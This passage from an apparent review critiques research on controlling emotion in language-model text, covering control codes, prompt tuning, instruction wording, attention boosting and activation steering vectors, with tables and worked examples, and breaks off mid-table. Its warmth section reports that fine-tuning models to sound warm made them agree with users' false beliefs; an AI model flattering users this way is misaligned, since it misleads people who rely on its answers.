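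It is also unclear why C3TG's perplexity is 4.0 in the main comparison but 18.7 under normal conditions in a later test of classifier errors, when accuracy is similar. The researchers don't explain the difference or name the model they used to measure perplexity. If 18.7 were the right figure for comparison, C3TG would have a higher perplexity than prompting, fine-tuning or PPLM.

The most specific result on emotion comes from a test with conflicting targets, fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0. C3TG missed its targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting and 0.27 for Model Arithmetic. Its other attributes also changed less, by 0.16 compared with 0.25 and 0.38. These two measures closely match the two sums in the energy that C3TG minimises, and Li and colleagues don't describe a separate set of classifiers for the evaluation. C3TG could therefore have done well by optimising for its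 own classifiers' scores, and no human readers checked whether the stories felt both joyful and frightening. The 90.4 percent accuracy in the main comparison is also an average over all the attributes, so it could hide much weaker control of anger or sadness.

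## Experiments with instructions, trained prompts and fine-tuning

Plain prompting came within a percentage point of C3TG's accuracy without expert models, classifiers or rewriting. An instruction such as "answer as if you feel anger" works because a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text, which includes the instruction. Trained prompts put a few learned vectors where the instruction would go. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, either to make it write angrily all the time or to teach it to do so only when given a certain label.

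### Labels in the training text

The usual historical starting point is CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019. They put a control code before each training text to describe what kind of text it was, such as a product review with a five-star rating. The model learned to predict each token from the earlier tokens and the code $c$:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)$$

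To get a positive text, the user starts the prompt with the code for a positive review.

Training on finished texts solves the lookahead problem. A story that opens with dread and ends happily is labeled "joy" from its first word, so the model can learn that such openings sometimes lead to joyful stories. A perfectly trained model would condition exactly on the label. But a control code is either present or absent, so its strength can't be adjusted. It also represents everything its training texts have in common, so a code for five-star reviews represents writing about products as well as positive sentiment.

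In *MultiTalk*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) collected about 320,000 lines of dialogue and used a classifier to label each reply as neutral or one of six emotions. They then fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 to write a reply given the conversation and a label. They also fine-tuned the same model on the same dialogues without labels, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the emotion from that of the training.

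| Model | Replies with the requested emotion | Perplexity | Emotion match, human readers (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 14% | 63.4 | 1.59 |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 14% | 7.0 | 1.64 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 51% | 7.5 | 2.18 |
| Fine-tuned with labels, balanced data | 54% | 8.3 | 2.11 |

Compared with fine-tuning without labels, fine-tuning with emotion labels raised perplexity by 7 percent and more than tripled accuracy. The labelled model's text scored as far more fluent than plain GPT-2's, but nearly all of that improvement came from learning to write dialogue rather than from emotion control, and the model that measured perplexity had learned from the same dialogues.

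The 14 percent is the success rate of a model that ignores the requested emotion. Every reply counts as exactly one of the seven labels, so such a model succeeds one time in seven if each label is requested equally often. Without labels, 65 percent of the replies were neutral, 8 percent each were joyful and surprised, and the other four emotions made up 4 or 5 percent each. By the KL formula, making every reply neutral requires a shift of only 0.43 nats, while making every reply angry requires about 3. The labelled model's accuracy followed the same order, at 84 percent for neutral, 60 for joy, 56 for surprise, and between 38 and 42 for the four rare emotions. Rare emotions also had fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Balancing the training data raised accuracy for anger from 39 to 48 percent, but it also raised perplexity.

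The 7 percent rise in perplexity may not mean that the text got worse. The unlabelled model produced mostly neutral replies, while the labelled one produced equal numbers for each emotion. If angry replies are harder to predict than neutral ones, average perplexity would rise even with exact conditioning. When Dou and colleagues retrieved existing replies instead of generating new ones, requiring the right emotion also raised perplexity, from 16.9 to 17.6.

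The 51 percent may be too high, because the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output. But human readers also noticed a clear improvement. They rated the generated replies about as close to the requested emotion as the retrieved ones, which scored 2.13.

### Prompts made of vectors

Prompt tuning trains a set of input vectors and leaves the model frozen. These vectors are the same size as the ones that represent ordinary tokens, but they don't have to correspond to any word. Zhang and Song found that about ten were enough to control sentiment. For GPT-2 Large, ten vectors contain 12,800 numbers, compared with about 774 million in the model. Prefix tuning is similar, but trains vectors for every layer instead of only the input.

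The usual method trains the vectors to make a set of labelled texts as likely as possible, so they capture more than sentiment. When Zhang and Song trained them on film reviews, 70 percent of the positive continuations and 57 percent of the negative ones contained one of ten film words, such as "movie" or "director". The figure was at most 10 percent for the other methods they tested. The model continued one prompt about doctors who treat Medicaid patients with "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film". The continuation is grammatical, and such text had low perplexity, but the prompt has nothing to do with films.

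DisCup, the alternative that Zhang and Song propose, takes its target words from the model instead of from the reviews. At each position in a training text, the frozen GPT-2 lists its $k$ most likely next tokens. A classifier gives each candidate $c$ a score $d(c)$, the probability that the text is positive if it continues with that token. Two sets of weights follow from these scores:

$$s(c)\propto e^{d(c)/\alpha},\qquad s'(c)\propto e^{(1-d(c))/\alpha}$$

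Here α is a small number (0.005 for positive sentiment), so small differences in score become large differences in weight. Training adjusts the prompt vectors $P$ to minimise

$$L=-\sum_{c}s(c)\ln p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\;-\;\sum_{c}s'(c)\ln\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\bigr)$$

The first sum makes positive candidates more likely, and the second makes negative ones less likely.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the candidates are "superb" with a score of 0.95, "good" with 0.94 and "cold" with 0.20. In the first sum, "superb" gets a weight of 0.88, "good" 0.12 and "cold" almost none. In the second, "cold" gets nearly all the weight.

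GPT-2's own probabilities affect the loss only by determining which tokens become candidates. If GPT-2 gave "good" a probability of 0.10 and "superb" 0.002, exact conditioning would keep "good" about fifty times as likely as "superb", whereas DisCup's first sum favours "superb" by seven to one. Ten vectors probably can't reproduce that target in every context, but the objective clearly favours emphatic words. Zhang and Song found that longer candidate lists, which let in more unlikely words, improved control but raised perplexity.

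The film words fell to about 3 percent of continuations. After neutral prompts, 95 percent of DisCup's texts were positive, compared with 78 percent for ordinary prompt tuning. DisCup's perplexity was higher, at 49 against 38, but five human raters gave it the better fluency score, 6.9 against 6.4 out of 10. They rated only 20 texts per method, so the difference in fluency could be due to chance. DisCup takes 0.94 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 seconds for GPT-2 Large and 37 seconds for PPLM.

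DisCup's diversity varied with the attribute being controlled. Its Dist-3 was 0.76 when the gowas positive text and 0.84 when the goal was to avoid toxic text. The two tests used different prompts, but Zhang and Song offer a sensible explanation, that text can be non-toxic in many more ways than it can be positive.

### A trade-off from sampling alone

Zhang and Song also tested what happens when only the sampling changes. They kept the same method and the same 5,000 neutral prompts, aimed for positive sentiment throughout, and varied how many of the most likely tokens the model could draw from:

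| Top-k | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity | Positive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 38.6 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 48.0 | 95.0% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 76.6 | 93.6% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 92.5 | 92.7% |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.6 for DExperts' sentiment control. Some increase was inevitable because GPT-2 Large both generated and scored the texts, and a larger k allows tokens to which it assigns lower probability.

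The first and last rows use the same control and differ only in sampling. The texts at k = 5 have more of the right sentiment, lower perplexity and less variety than those at k = 50, so sampling alone produced what looks like a trade-off between control and diversity.

The table also undermines the paper's comparison of fluency between DisCup and DExperts. With k = 10, DisCup has a lower perplexity than DExperts (about 48 against 61) but is less diverse (Dist-3 of 0.77 against 0.84). Raising k to 50 increases DisCup's Dist-3 to 0.84 and its perplexity to 92.5. DExperts therefore has the lower perplexity at equal diversity, and DisCup's apparent advantage in fluency came at least partly from sampling with a small k.

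### How to name the emotion in an instruction

Models that follow instructions need no extra training, but the user still has to describe the emotion somehow. Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT is Devastated and LLaMA is Content*, compared four ways of doing this:

- an English word, such as "anxious";
- levels of valence, arousal and dominance in words, such as "very low" or "high";
- the same three dimensions as numbers from −5 to 5;
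- an emoji.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote sentences for 18 emotions, each containing three required keywords. In the first test, 108 people judged GPT-4's sentences and 100 judged Llama's. Each participant saw an emotion in one of the four forms and picked the best match from four sentences, one generated from each form. Random choice would pick each sentence 25 percent of the time.

People who saw a word picked the sentence generated from that word 61.9 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5 percent for Llama. Verbal levels also did well with GPT-4, at 52.0 percent, but not with Llama. Entropy shows how scattered the choices were, with lower values meaning more agreement:

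| Form shown to participants | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Verbal levels | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Numbers | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Emoji | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Words did best for both models. Choudhury and colleagues write that numbers did worst for both, but by their own figures verbal levels did worst for Llama.

The verbal levels also lose information. "Devastated" and "embarrassed" both become very low valence, high arousal and low dominance, so no model could use that description to distinguish them. Emojis can fail worse, and in one example the emoji for "anxious" produced a sentence about being happy to have passed a maths final.

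In a second test, participants rated how well each sentence conveyed its emotion and whether it sounded like something they would say. GPT-4's sentences scored higher on both questions when the prompt gave the emotion in words rather than numbers. Words also scored higher than emojis on the second question. The way a user specifies an emotion can therefore affect how natural the text sounds. A steering experiment that uses a poorly worded instruction as its baseline will make steering look better than it is.

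Some researchers use a search program to find the wording of a prompt. The survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly adds, replaces and deletes parts of a prompt to find versions that better produce the intended emotion. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization of Large Language Model Prompts for Balancing Sentiments* (2024) searches for prompts whose output combines two conflicting emotions. Its method keeps a population of prompts and favours those that no other prompt beats on both emotions. The results for joy and sadness improved over 30 rounds.

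One prompt the search found asks for a single-sentence story about "cyclical reminiscence, where forgotten memories ebb and flow like the tides". The resulting text scored 0.40 and 0.57 on the two emotions. The prompt names neither joy nor sadness but produces the mixture by specifying the story's subject, so a hundred stories from it would probably all be about memory. Searching for a high emotion score can therefore reduce variety across outputs without making any single story less fluent.

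### Instructions compared with steering vectors

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison on emotions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 50 questions for each of six emotions. It was instructed to respond "as if you are feeling" the emotion and to express it clearly. An answer succeeded if an emotion classifier scored the target emotion above 0.5. An LLM judge rated fluency from 0 to 2.

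They also tested ways of making an instruction stronger. Their own method, InstaBoost, multiplies the attention on each instruction token by a constant $M$, then rescales all the attention weights to add up to one. If the instruction has 10 percent of the attention, $M$ = 5 raises its share to 36 percent and $M$ = 19 raises it to 68 percent. Changing $M$ therefore adjusts the strength of a written instruction, which normally can't be adjusted. SpotLight, an earlier method, instead guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the attention.

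The table gives the success rate followed by the fluency score. The steering vector is again a difference between average activations on GoEmotions comments.

| Method | Anger | Joy | Sadness | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0%, 1.90 | 20%, 1.90 | 2%, 1.90 | 4%, 1.90 |
| Instruction | 70%, 1.98 | 38%, 1.84 | 60%, 1.82 | 69%, 1.76 |
| InstaBoost | 78%, 2.00 | 66%, 1.76 | 94%, 1.48 | 88%, 1.74 |
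| SpotLight | 100%, 1.16 | 68%, 1.78 | 98%, 1.04 | 93%, 1.42 |
| Steering vector | 54%, 1.88 | 90%, 1.16 | 74%, 1.18 | 53%, 1.20 |

The plain instruction raised the average success rate from 4 to 69 percent and lowered fluency by only 0.14 points. Most of that loss came from fear, where fluency was 1.34. Fluency averaged 1.85 for the other five emotions, almost the same as without an instruction.

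The steering vector succeeded less often on average and reduced fluency much more, but it was far better at producing joy, with a success rate of 90 percent against 38 percent. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, so this difference is too large to be chance. The vector did worst on surprise, with 6 percent success and a fluency of 0.20. The low fluency is strange because Guardieiro and colleagues chose settings that kept average fluency at 1 or above on a separate set of questions, and they don't explain the drop.

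Stronger control damaged different qualities depending on the method. When asked to define art while expressing sadness, the model with a strong steering vector repeated "a feeling that is a sense of loss" in a loop. With SpotLight at a high setting, it wrote that it felt deep sadness and never mentioned art. The fluency judge was told to ignore relevance, so only a separate relevance score could reflect SpotLight's failure. With InstaBoost, the answer stayed on topic even at $M$ = 19, but its fluency score fell from 2 to 1.

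Several of the sad answers that Guardieiro and colleagues print include stage directions such as "sigh" or "sobs", which probably make the emotion easy for a classifier to detect. If most of the 50 sad answers open with a sigh, the answers have become less varied, but the scores for success, fluency and relevance wouldn't reflect this.

Prompting has an even larger lead in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 assorted concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An LLM judge scored whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's request and read fluently. The overall score, from 0 to 2, was the harmonic mean of these three. Averaged over two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored 0.894, three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and a difference-of-averages steering vector like the one in the emotion test scored 0.239.

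The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, even if the other two are high. Still, Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept separately, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the steering vector's score hardly changed. Every method whose strength the researchers varied became worse at following the user's request as the strength increased.

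Most AxBench concepts are unlike emotions, and steering seems to do better on broad attitudes than on specific content. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same kind of model. Steering scored only 51.4 on imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them, while prompting scored 89.1. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested sentiment directly, and the best activation method averaged 2.37 on it, while prompting scored around 3.0 across all the paper's tests. But activation methods could match or beat prompting when the target was very general, so they would presumably work better for "positive" than for "quietly relieved".

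*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers an explanation for prompting's lead over steering. It found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas common steering methods change them by a similar amount at every token. A steering method trained to imitate the prompt's variation from token to token outperformed other steering methods, especially among coherent answers, and compared well with prompting on AxBench. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) adds that a prompt acts only at the start of the context but can guide text written much later, because each new token can draw on it through attention. An angry sentence needs few angry words, so a method that steers "the" and "of" as strongly as "furious" may harm the text without making it any angrier.

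### Numerical precision

Researchers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, as Choudhury and colleagues did with Llama. This could affect both the emotion and the fluency of the generated text. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *LLM-based Affective Text Generation Quality Based on Different Quantization Values*, tested five models at 8, 16 and 32 bits. They used ten prompts, such as "Write a text that expresses joy", with seven emotions. A classifier scored the emotion and GPT-4o scored fluency from 1 to 5.

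| Model | Emotion F1 at 8 / 16 / 32 bits | Fluency at 8 / 16 / 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.63 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.70 | 2.7 / 2.8 / 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 3.6 / 3.5 / 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 4.6 / 4.6 / 4.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.66 | 4.6 / 4.5 / 4.5 |

The five models' emotion scores average 0.71 at 8 bits and 0.69 at 32, so the researchers' table doesn't support their claim that lower precision reduced these scores by 3.6 points on average. Fluency was also slightly higher at 8 bits. The changes go in different directions for different models, and going from 16 to 32 bits should barely alter what a model writes, so much of the variation is probably noise.

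As precision increased, the largest Llama model's emotion score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 and its fluency fell from 3.6 to 2.9, even though the request for emotion never changed. In a steering experiment, such noise could be mistaken for clear evidence that stronger emotion reduces fluency.

The choice of model mattered far more than numerical precision. At 8 bits, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had the same emotion score, but Llama 2 scored 2.8 for fluency and Mistral scored 4.6, so a model can express the right emotion even when its text is clumsy.

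### Warmth and factual errors

Fluency and diversity scores can stay high while the content gets worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. Warmth is a common reason to control a chatbot's emotional tone, though it is not one of the basic emotions. The researchers had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained the five models on the rewrites.

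They then asked the models questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The 2026 journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, has a more cautious title but gives the same range.

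The errors increased most when the user expressed sadness or suggested a wrong answer. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". A kind reply that agrees about London can still be grammatical, relevant and varied in its wording.

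Ibrahim and colleagues did more than most researchers in this field to separate the effect of style from that of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points.

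Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. In the two models tested this way, error rates rose by as much as 12 and 14 points when the user stated a false belief. Instructions may be safer than fine-tuning, or they may have made the models less warm than fine-tuning did. Telling which is true would require comparing error rates at the same level of warmth.

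## Experiments that add emotion vectors to a model's activations

Telling a model to sound angry changes the activations it computes while writing. In activation steering, researchers measure that change in advance and add it to the model's activations instead of giving the instruction.

### Building a steering vector

A researcher runs the model on angry texts and on neutral ones, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Averaging over the tokens in each text, and then over the texts, gives one vector for each group. The steering vector is the difference between the two, and during generation a program adds a multiple of it to the activations at each token:

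$$v = \bar h_{\text{angry}} - \bar h_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, the first rising with anger and the second with how much the text is about trains. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which rarely have such simple meanings. Two angry complaints about trains give (6, 5) and (8, 7), for an average of (7, 6). Two neutral comments on other subjects give (1, 1) and (3, 3), for an average of (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (5, 4). If the model is writing about soup, with activations of (2, 0), adding half the vector gives (4.5, 2). The text becomes angrier, but it also becomes more about trains.

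Matching the texts by topic avoids this. If the neutral texts are also about trains and average (2, 6), the vector is (5, 0), and steering makes the soup text angrier without bringing in trains.

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. It adds to a model's activations the difference between those for two short prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". A vector from a single pair also reflects any other differences between the two prompts. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this problem by averaging the differences over many pairs. In the same year, Konen and colleagues built style vectors from existing texts, including GoEmotions comments, by comparing the average activations for one style with those for the others. Diallo and colleagues later had 190 people rate text steered with such vectors. All these methods assume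 that an emotion corresponds at least roughly to one direction in the activations.

### Emotion vectors at every layer

In *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) made their pairs from the model's own answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write 500 questions, 100 for each of five emotions (joy, anger, disgust, fear and sadness). A typical question asks how you felt when you heard about your promotion. The model they were steering answered each question twice, neutrally and with the emotion, and they averaged the differences in activations between the two answers. This gave each emotion one vector per layer, which they added at every layer at once. Most of their tests used a "base" vector, the average of the five emotions, which makes text emotional in general.

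A strength of 1 is larger than it sounds because this method adds a vector at every layer, which counts much of the same change repeatedly. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, the residual stream, so the difference at layer 20 already includes what the first 19 layers contributed. If the difference grew evenly over 32 layers, and later layers passed on whatever was added unchanged, the final activations would move 16.5 times as far as they do in a real emotional answer. The actual figure will be different because real layers rescale their input and transform it in other ways.

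The test set had 400 questions. The researchers took 250 of them from the 500 that had produced the vectors, so the test partly reuses the situations the vectors came from. The other 150 were new and neutral, such as "Is there a form I need to fill out?" Here are the results at strengths 0, 1 and 2 for three of the eleven models, followed by the average of all eleven:

| Model | Perplexity | Answers on topic | Answers classified as emotional |
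|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 / 5.3 / 2.5 | 93 / 61 / 32% | 33 / 85 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20.2 / 7.5 / 1.6 | 61 / 67 / 46% | 44 / 92 / 85% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.7 / 5.3 / 7.3 | 99 / 98 / 69% | 62 / 78 / 98% |
| Average of eleven | 7.1 / 6.5 / 6.3 | 93 / 88 / 63% | 52 / 72 / 92% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the vectors have a negligible effect on fluency, and count the fall in Llama 3.1's perplexity at strength 2 as an improvement. But only a third of that model's answers were still on topic. Gemma's perplexity of 1.6 means the scoring model gave each token a probability of about 0.63 on average. Ordinary prose is much less predictable, so the text was probably repeating itself. The perplexity also includes the question, which the steered model didn't write, so the answers alone may well have been even more predictable.

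Gemma alone is responsible for the falling average. Without it, average perplexity rises from 5.8 to 6.8.

The on-topic scores are more informative. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 increased the share of emotional answers by 20 percentage points and lowered the on-topic score by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 increased the emotional share by another 20 points but lowered the on-topic score by 25. This matches the theory of weak steering, which predicts that the gain grows in proportion to strength while the damage grows faster.

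Dong and colleagues also subtracted the base vector, using a strength of −1, to make the text less emotional. In seven of the eleven models, perplexity rose both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. By the averaging test, at least part of this rise should come from the method itself. The test is only approximate here, because a strength of −1 doesn't select exactly the texts that a strength of 1 leaves out.

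Emotions responded differently to the same strength. For Llama 2 7B, a classifier's average score for joy rose from 23 percent to 61 percent at strength 1 and 92 percent at strength 2, but dropped to 34 percent at strength 4. Sadness rose from 24 percent to 35, 76 and 83 percent at the same strengths. In all four models tested this way, scores for sadness and disgust were still rising between strengths 2 and 4. Dong and colleagues found that fear dropped in Llama 2 7B because the vector had become too long compared with the model's own activations, which made the model repeat itself. MiniCPM, by contrast, only weakly followed the original instructions to be emotional, so its vectors were short and needed a strength of 4 to work well.

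Their printed examples also show changes in content. When asked when the store closes, an unsteered model answers 9 p.m. With the base vector, it gives the same time but adds a second speaker who had been worried about not making it. With the anger vector, Llama 3.1 answers "How are you today?" by saying twice, in capitals, that it is a slave to the bills. With the sadness vector, a model asked how it felt about losing a close friend replies "I'm so sorry for your loss", offering sympathy to the person asking instead of describing its own feelings.

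### What a proof of fluency would have to assume

Dong and colleagues write that their approach controls emotion "without compromising its fluency or coherence". A limited version of this guarantee is easy to prove. If steering changes every logit by at most ε, the log-probability of any token changes by at most 2ε. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most 2ε per token, or $2\varepsilon T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the limit is 2 nats.

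Getting a small ε requires assuming that the vectors are short compared with the activations and that the later layers don't amplify them much. If each of 31 later layers amplified a change by 10 percent, a shift at the first layer would end up about 19 times as large. Dong and colleagues report that at a strength of 4, the vectors were too long for the model to decode normally, so the first assumption had failed.

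A proof would also have to assume that small changes in probability cause only small changes in quality. A text can stay close to the base model in KL divergence and still contain one wrong word that changes the rest of the story, since everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. A proof could therefore show that very weak steering does little harm, but not that the same is true of steering strong enough to make 92 percent of answers emotional. The on-topic scores suggest that steering this strong does a lot of harm.

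### How EmoVec builds its vectors

Yong and colleagues' method, EmoVec, also compares a model's emotional and neutral answers, but includes several steps meant to remove the influence of topic. They prepared 160 scenarios for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, meant to suit the emotion without naming it, and used half of them to build the vectors. In one scenario for anger, your partner has spent much of your shared emergency fund without asking, and the question is how you feel inside.

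The vectors come from these steps:

1. The model answers each scenario twice, once factually and once with vivid emotion. An LLM judge scores both answers, and only pairs with good scores stay in the dataset.
2. For scenario $t$ and emotion $e$, averaging the activations over each answer's tokens and subtracting gives the shift $\Delta_{e,t}$.
3. Centring subtracts the average shift for that emotion: $\Delta'_{e,t} = \Delta_{e,t} - \bar\Delta_e$.
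4. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the centred shifts vary most, over all emotions together. Removing the top $k$ directions is meant to remove differences of topic.
5. The emotion vector $v_e$ is the direction in which the remaining shifts for that emotion vary most, with its length set to 1.

The third step causes a problem because EmoVec, as printed, subtracts the average shift for an emotion, $\bar\Delta_e$, and builds the final vector from the remainder. That average shift is the usual steering vector, which Dong and colleagues add to their models.

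Suppose two joyful scenarios have shifts of (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number represents joy and the second represents, for example, how much the answer talks about family. Their average, (3, 0), is a good joy vector. Centring subtracts this average, which removes joy and leaves shifts of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction of greatest variation is then family. Its sign is arbitrary because (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line, so adding the vector could make the answer talk about family more or less.

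The formula can still recover the joy direction if the scenarios differ mainly in how joyful the answers are. For example, shifts of (2, 0) and (4, 0) become (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which vary along that direction. But the fourth step removes the directions of greatest variation, so it might well remove this one. Even if it didn't, the direction's sign would still be arbitrary.

One of the paper's figures suggests that the code differs from the printed formulas. Yong and colleagues plot the shifts after the fourth step and describe compact, well-separated clusters, one for each emotion. Under the printed formulas, each emotion's shifts average zero after centring, and removing directions doesn't change that, so all eight clusters should overlap around the same point. Separate clusters would make sense if the code instead subtracted a single average across all emotions, which would preserve the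 differences between them.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses a similar form of centring. The researchers wrote each event in six emotional variants and subtracted the average of the six from each one. This removes what the variants share, such as the event, and keeps what distinguishes joy from anger. They treat the average as a neutral baseline, although it will lean toward the unpleasant if most of the six emotions are unpleasant. Adding the resulting vectors produced the intended emotion in 91 percent of test cases.

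The texts used to find the directions to remove also matter. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post on sycophancy in language models, takes the directions from 600 neutral stories and removes enough of them to account for about half of those stories' variance. Neutral stories differ in topic and wording but hardly in emotion, so this procedure is less likely to remove emotion by accident than EmoVec's, which takes its directions from the emotional shifts themselves.

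### EmoVec's results

Yong and colleagues tested the vectors on the other 80 scenarios for each emotion, with five answers per scenario and condition. At a strength of 50, steering raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average emotion score from 69.5 to 84.2. Scores rose for every emotion, including joy (80 to 92), anger (65 to 83) and sadness (60 to 75). The unsteered average was already within the range that the judge's scale defines as strong and vivid expression (61 to 80), although the researchers call the unsteered answers "emotionally flattened". Strong emotion is unsurprising even without steering, because the questions ask how the model feels in an upsetting or happy situation. The test therefore shows that steering can make emotional answers more emotional, but it doesn't cover neutral questions, such as when a store closes.

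Scores for individual emotions also increase less regularly than the averages. With Llama 3.1 8B, disgust scored 51 without steering, then 62, 54 and 63 at strengths of 5, 10 and 50. In the largest model, trust stayed within a point of 77 throughout.

The content probably changed along with the emotion. GPT-4o scored how well the steered answer kept the intent and factual content of the unsteered one, and gave 90.6, 86.9 and 76.8 out of 100 at strengths of 5, 10 and 50. Similarity to the unsteered answer also fell, to 0.80 at a strength of 50, but this is weaker evidence because a change of tone alone could explain it. Neither measure has a baseline from pairs of unsteered answers. Yong and colleagues nevertheless describe tone and content as "approximately orthogonal", meaning that changing one should leave the other unchanged.

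The paper also says that EmoVec largely preserves fluency and coherence, and that even strong steering doesn't cause repetition, but neither the main text nor the appendices report perplexity, a fluency score or any measure of diversity to support this. The abstract mentions ablation studies, which would show what each step contributes, but the paper contains no results from them. The paper describes a human evaluation that includes ratings of how well the content was preserved, but it gives results only for emotion.

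A control that adds a random vector of the same length is missing. It would be particularly useful for showing how much of the gain depends on having found the right direction, which we can't assume while the centring step is in doubt.

### What a vector does at the last layer

EmoVec adds its vector at the last layer, where the effect is simple enough to calculate. The model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. Ignoring normalisation for the moment, steering gives

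$$\tilde z = W(h+\alpha v) = z + \alpha Wv$$

The product $Wv$ contains one number, $b_l$, for each token $l$ in the vocabulary, and these numbers do not depend on the preceding text. Adding the vector therefore changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, $\alpha b_l$, and the probabilities become $\tilde p(l) \propto p(l)\,e^{\alpha b_l}$.

Affect-LM used the same kind of fixed bonus. Reweighting with a classifier is more flexible, because a good classifier would stop favouring "happy" after "I am not", while a fixed bonus would be just as large there as after "I am".

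Researchers can inspect these bonuses by listing the tokens that score highest in $Wv$. For Sofroniew and colleagues' "guilty" vector, the top five are guilt, conscience, guilty, shame and blamed. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports messier lists for a Gemma model, with a French word ending and an uncommon Korean syllable among the highest-scoring tokens for "guilty". Adding those vectors at layer 31, where they come from, could still work if later layers turned them into sensible words. Adding them at the last layer would give the fragments the largest bonuses.

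Llama and Qwen models also normalise the final activations, rescaling them to a standard length before computing the logits. Yong and colleagues describe adding the vector to the final residual stream, which comes before this step. (If their code adds it afterwards, the fixed bonus is the whole story.) Let $c$ be the standard length, with any learned scaling included in $W$. The unsteered logits are $z = cWh/\lVert h\rVert$, and the steered ones are

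$$\tilde z = \frac{cW(h+\alpha v)}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert} = r\,z + s\,B, \qquad r=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert},\quad s=\frac{\alpha}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert},\quad B = cWv$$

In terms of probabilities,

$$\tilde p(l) \propto p(l)^{\,r}\,e^{\,sB_l}$$

All the information about the preceding text is in $p(l)$. As α grows, $r$ shrinks toward 0, so the preceding text matters less. The bonus stops growing because $s$ can't go above 1 in the long run. Raising a distribution to the power $r$ is the same as sampling at a temperature of $1/r$, so strong steering also acts like a high temperature.

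If $v$ is at right angles to $h$ and α is half the length of $h$, then $r$ is 0.89 and $s$ is 0.45. If α is twice the length of $h$, then $r$ is 0.45 and $s$ is 0.89. The next table applies these two strengths to four words that could follow "The train was", using invented logits and bonuses for joy. The last column uses the same bonus as the strong setting but keeps the context at full weight.

| Next word | Logit $z$ | Bonus $B$ | No steering | α = half of $\lVert h\rVert$ | α = twice $\lVert h\rVert$ | Same bonus, $r$ = 1 |
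|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 4 | 0 | 70.5% | 54.5% | 6.7% | 31.0% |
| early | 3 | 0 | 25.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
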